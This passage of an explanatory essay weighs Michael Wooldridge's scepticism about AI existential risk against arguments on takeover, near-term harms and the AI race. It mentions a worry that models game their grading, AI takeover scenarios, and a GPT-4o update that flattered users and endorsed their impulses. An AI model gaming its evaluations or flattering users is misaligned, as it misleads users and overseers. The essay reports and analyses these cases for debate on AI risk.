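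Wooldridge's demand for a plausible scenario is fair, since people who predict an unprecedented event should be able to explain how it would happen. But the lack of a detailed scenario is weak evidence of safety when the systems in question do not exist yet. Similarly, a chess novice who cannot say how a grandmaster would beat them should still expect to lose.

### Is a singularity credible?

Chalmers's *The Singularity* defines a singularity, or intelligence explosion, as a rapid increase to far more than human intelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. According to the blog review, Wooldridge mainly objected in the 2020 book that forecasts of a singularity extrapolate from growth in computing hardware, when the real limit on AI is software, which develops much more slowly.

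The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general version of the case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders, including Chalmers and Bostrom, have not adequately supported. These assumptions greatly affect the outcome. If every generation of AI improves on the last by 10%, ability reaches about 117 times its starting level after fifty improvements. If the first improvement is 10% but each later one is half the size of the one before, ability levels off about 21% above the start, however many generations follow. Machines improve themselves in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, or whether it makes sense to measure ability with a single number.

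Wooldridge's point about software has held up less well than Thorstad's point about growth. Language models improved quickly in part because developers trained them on far more hardware, so progress in hardware contributed to progress in software. The models also write software now, which they did not do when Wooldridge published the book.

The more serious difficulty is that takeover does not require a singularity. Christiano's worry about models that game their grading would also apply to systems that improve steadily under human direction, provided they become capable enough. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, is close to Wooldridge on whether a singularity is likely. He told Robert Wiblin in a podcast recorded in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade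 away. According to the episode summary, "probably" is the key word. If Wooldridge is right that a singularity is not credible, the fastest route to takeover is closed and people have more time to notice and fix problems, but slower routes remain.

### Does the fear outrun the evidence?

When Bi asked why the idea of existential risk had gained such a following, Wooldridge first gave a fairly respectable reason: the probability is low, but the outcome would be the worst thing ever, and multiplying the two suggests that people should start to think about it. He added that the debate had become "slightly hysterical" after ChatGPT's release. Bi then suggested that the attraction was almost religious, like that of Christian movements expecting the end of the world. Wooldridge agreed and compared the fear to a parent's nightmare of a child who turns on them, which is also the plot of *Frankenstein*.

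He may well be right about the appeal of the story, but the origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. As Bi noted, people can be drawn to climate change for quasi-religious reasons even though the climate really is changing. The opposite belief could be explained in the same way, since it is comforting to think that one's own field will not cause a catastrophe.

About eight billion people are alive, so if the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1%, as Bengio's formula gave with the more sceptical estimates, the expected loss is 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives. That is eight times the loss from a disaster certain to kill a million people. The two losses would be equal if the chance of extinction were 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. By this calculation, a person can consider takeover very improbable and still have good reason to want some people working on the risk.

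The calculation treats a small chance of losing everyone as equivalent to the certain loss of a smaller number, and it leaves out future generations, which would make the loss much larger. It also relies on the 0.1% figure, although nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened. If invented probabilities are acceptable, a sufficiently terrible story can justify almost any amount of concern, which is roughly Wooldridge's objection. The calculation also gives the size of the risk, not the value of working on it. Research that cut the probability from 0.1% to 0.09% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but the same effort would save none if nobody knows how to reduce the risk.

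Wooldridge answers that attention is limited and that talk of extinction crowds out other harms. This argument concerns how much attention takeover should get, and it is compatible with giving it some. It also assumes that the probability of takeover is low. He told Bi that "most people accept that this is not tremendously plausible", but Christiano does not. Christiano estimates the probability at 22%, so he is not appealing to a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and takeover clearly matters if the probability is anywhere near his estimate.

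## The dangers Wooldridge ranks higher and what he would do

According to Evans, Wooldridge thinks people overstate AI's existential threat and understate the harms, some of them fatal, that it can already cause. Wooldridge has not published a ranked list of these harms, but four stand out in his lectures and interviews: confident wrong answers, disinformation, software that watches and manages workers, and a public disaster caused by a rushed release.

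### The harms he puts first

His February 2026 lecture, "This is not the AI we were promised", was mainly about wrong answers. The official announcement, the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), describes chatbots as systems that "simply don't know, and can't tell, what is true and what isn't". A false continuation of a text can be as likely as a true one and just as fluent, so the reader gets no warning. The announcement adds that the models are "comically suggestible", so a user who hints at the wrong answer may well get it back.

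Hertford College reports that Wooldridge contrasted this with what he called "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem. EVE works this way, and any answer it gives is correct for the model it was given.

He gave Evans the example of a teenager who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot about the symptoms and gets bad advice. He expected people to die because companies release products without proper safeguards. Three doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), described a comparable case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never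 saw his conversation, so they could not know what the chatbot had told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

Disinformation requires a person who wants to deceive. AI lets that person make convincing fakes cheaply, and social media spreads them before anyone can check. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin from the national broadcaster and showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Meta removed it and Connolly won easily, but the video might have changed the result of a closer election.

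Wooldridge also worries about AI acting as a boss, with software that reads employees' emails, gives them constant feedback and perhaps decides whom to fire. Such software turns people's work into data and scores it, leaving them little chance to question the score. Milder versions are already common. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for the OECD paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Many of these tools are simple programs, so the survey is better evidence about how widely firms accept management by software than about AI itself.

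Wooldridge predicts a different kind of disaster, a single failure that everyone hears about. The Royal Society's announcement does not mention it, but RNZ's account of the lecture gives two examples: a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. Either could permanently damage public trust in AI.

A smaller incident shows how commercial pressure can override a warning. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because its other tests and the reactions of trial users looked good.

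Other experts share some of these priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, the category closest to the teenager's case, came eighth, and twentieth when specialists rated how severe each risk was. The survey therefore supports Wooldridge on disinformation more than on wrong answers. But fewer than 27% of the experts chose even the most common answer, so Wooldridge is not departing from a consensus.

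### Does talk of extinction crowd these harms out?

Wooldridge told Evans that the debate over existential risk can "suck all the air out of the room", with the danger "that nothing else ever gets discussed". Researchers have tested part of this causal claim.

The main test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, nothing. Everyone then rated a range of outcomes. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops a team from picking whichever result looks best afterwards.

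As intended, the catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such stories crowd out other worries, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table shows the differences in those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

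| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
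| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results leans toward Wooldridge's view. Its p-value is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

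But a participant can raise both ratings at once, whereas ministers' time and research budgets are fixed. Wooldridge was complaining about what gets discussed and regulated, so the experiments don't test much of his complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Bi claimed in the interview with Wooldridge that existential risk took the dominant share of funding and talent, but gave no figures.

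*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also points out that ChatGPT may have set off both the investment boom and the alarm about extinction, in which case the alarm need not have caused the boom. The paper accepts, however, that talk of existential risk could distract if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not exist yet and openly played down current harms.

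Talking about extinction may not even be a very good way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigners who want the public to care about AI therefore have their own reason to talk about the harms on Wooldridge's list. Wooldridge told Bi that the debate had calmed down and was focusing more on actual risks. On balance, the claim looks weak as an account of public opinion and unproven for institutions.

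### Why companies keep going

Game theory may explain why AI companies might rush even if they all have reason to prevent a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. Headline, part of Hachette, published Wooldridge's book on the subject, *Life Lessons from Game Theory: The Art of Thinking Strategically in a Complex World*. According to Hachette's description, people too often see game theory as a science of conflict and greed, when it also shows what makes cooperation possible. The race between AI companies can illustrate both the conflict and the conditions for cooperation.

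Suppose two firms each have a new model and must choose whether to test it longer or release it now. The payoffs below are illustrative, with firm A's listed first. Levinson (2026) uses the same numbers in *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* for two suspects deciding whether to inform on each other.

| | Firm B tests longer | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
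| **Firm A tests longer** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A releases now** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests longer, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by testing. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. So both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested longer. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

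Whether the real race has these payoffs is disputed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, applies the model to competition over AGI, while *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* rejects it. The payoffs depend heavily on how bad a disaster would be for the firm that causes it. If winning the race alone were worth 2 instead of 5, because the winner might be ruined too, each firm would prefer to test as long as the other did. Both testing and both releasing would then be equilibria, and each firm would need to trust the other to test. In Wooldridge's scenario, however, the firm that rushes collects all the profit from being early and bears only part of the harm from lost public trust, so it is again tempted to rush.

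The table also represents the race as a single decision, but companies release models repeatedly. Suppose each firm tests properly until the other cheats, then releases early in every later round, much like the retaliation in RACE's file-sharing game. Let δ be how much a firm values the next round compared with the present one. Testing forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Testing is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more, so two patient firms can both keep testing without any outside authority.

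But the firms must be able to see each other cheat. If a firm can cheat for two rounds before its rival notices, δ has to be at least about 0.71. If a firm believes the next model could give it a permanent lead, later rounds matter little to it, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter it. A regulator can help in either case by changing the payoffs directly. In this example, any fine above 2 for releasing early makes testing the better choice whatever the other firm does.

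### A company that waited

In November 2026 one AI company, Anthropic, did hold back alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

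In the two-firm game, a company that waits alone gets nothing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the real payoffs are different because a reputation for responsibility attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The evidence is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce.

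The delay may also have set Anthropic back only slightly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

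Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects more from this promise. If the rule stayed in force throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These estimated delays are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

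So the delay shows that a company can exercise some restraint without an agreement. It is weak evidence that a company would accept a costly delay while its rivals carried on, and Amodei himself is asking for legislation that would bind them all.

### What Wooldridge would regulate

Wooldridge's advice is less specific than Amodei's. He told Evans that the challenge is to support people who want to innovate while preventing the technology from spreading "in such a way that it becomes impossible to govern". His worst case is what the British government called the Wild West, in which anyone can get a powerful model with no safeguards. He wants regulation and governance to address abuses happening now and in the next few years. He also thinks social media companies are obliged to detect gross misinformation and stop it spreading. He responded to the objection that this restricts free speech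 by saying that the companies should do more about "manifest falsehoods".

Preventing uncontrolled spread would probably require limits on models that anyone can download and modify, since users can remove the safeguards. Wooldridge did not propose such limits in the interview or say which uses of AI the law should leave unregulated.

Wooldridge does not seem to have called for a general slowdown or a pause in development. But his prediction of a disaster is an argument for slower release, at least in cars, aviation and medicine, where mistakes can kill people. Developers could do this and still train new models as fast as before. Amodei's proposed rules on risk assessment, testing and outside evaluators could serve Wooldridge's purposes if the tests cover bad medical advice as well as weapons. Amodei also proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but this addresses a danger Wooldridge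 does not find credible.

Wooldridge has also suggested a technical remedy for wrong answers, drawn from his own field. One language model would write a text and a second would criticise it until they agreed on a factual statement. This could catch careless errors, but two models trained on similar data may make the same error, and then their agreement would only make it look more reliable.

### The House of Lords inquiry

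Wooldridge was a specialist adviser to the inquiry into large language models by the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Specialist advisers provide expertise, but the committee's members decide what its report says. The call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, and the report came out in February 2024.

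The committee defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It thought this unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, particularly as openly available models spread. It considered fears of an existential threat exaggerated, and thought it almost certain that none would materialise within three years and highly likely that none would within ten. It still recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024).

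The committee also concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted the government to give more attention to AI's opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, and it warned of a "real and growing" danger that large companies would shape the rules in their own favour. This is the crowding-out claim applied to a government. The committee had heard months of evidence, but its conclusion is still a judgement, and it did not measure what ministers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Its views clearly resemble Wooldridge's, but no public evidence shows how much he influenced them.

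UK Parliament's *Large language models* records that the Conservative government replied on 2 May 2024, two months before it lost office. The new Labour government said that July that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. In January 2025 it adopted a plan to expand the use of AI across the economy, much as the committee had urged. The next month it changed the name of its testing body from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government had moved closer to the committee's position on growth and security, but several of the social harms that worry Wooldridge remained outside the institute's main work.
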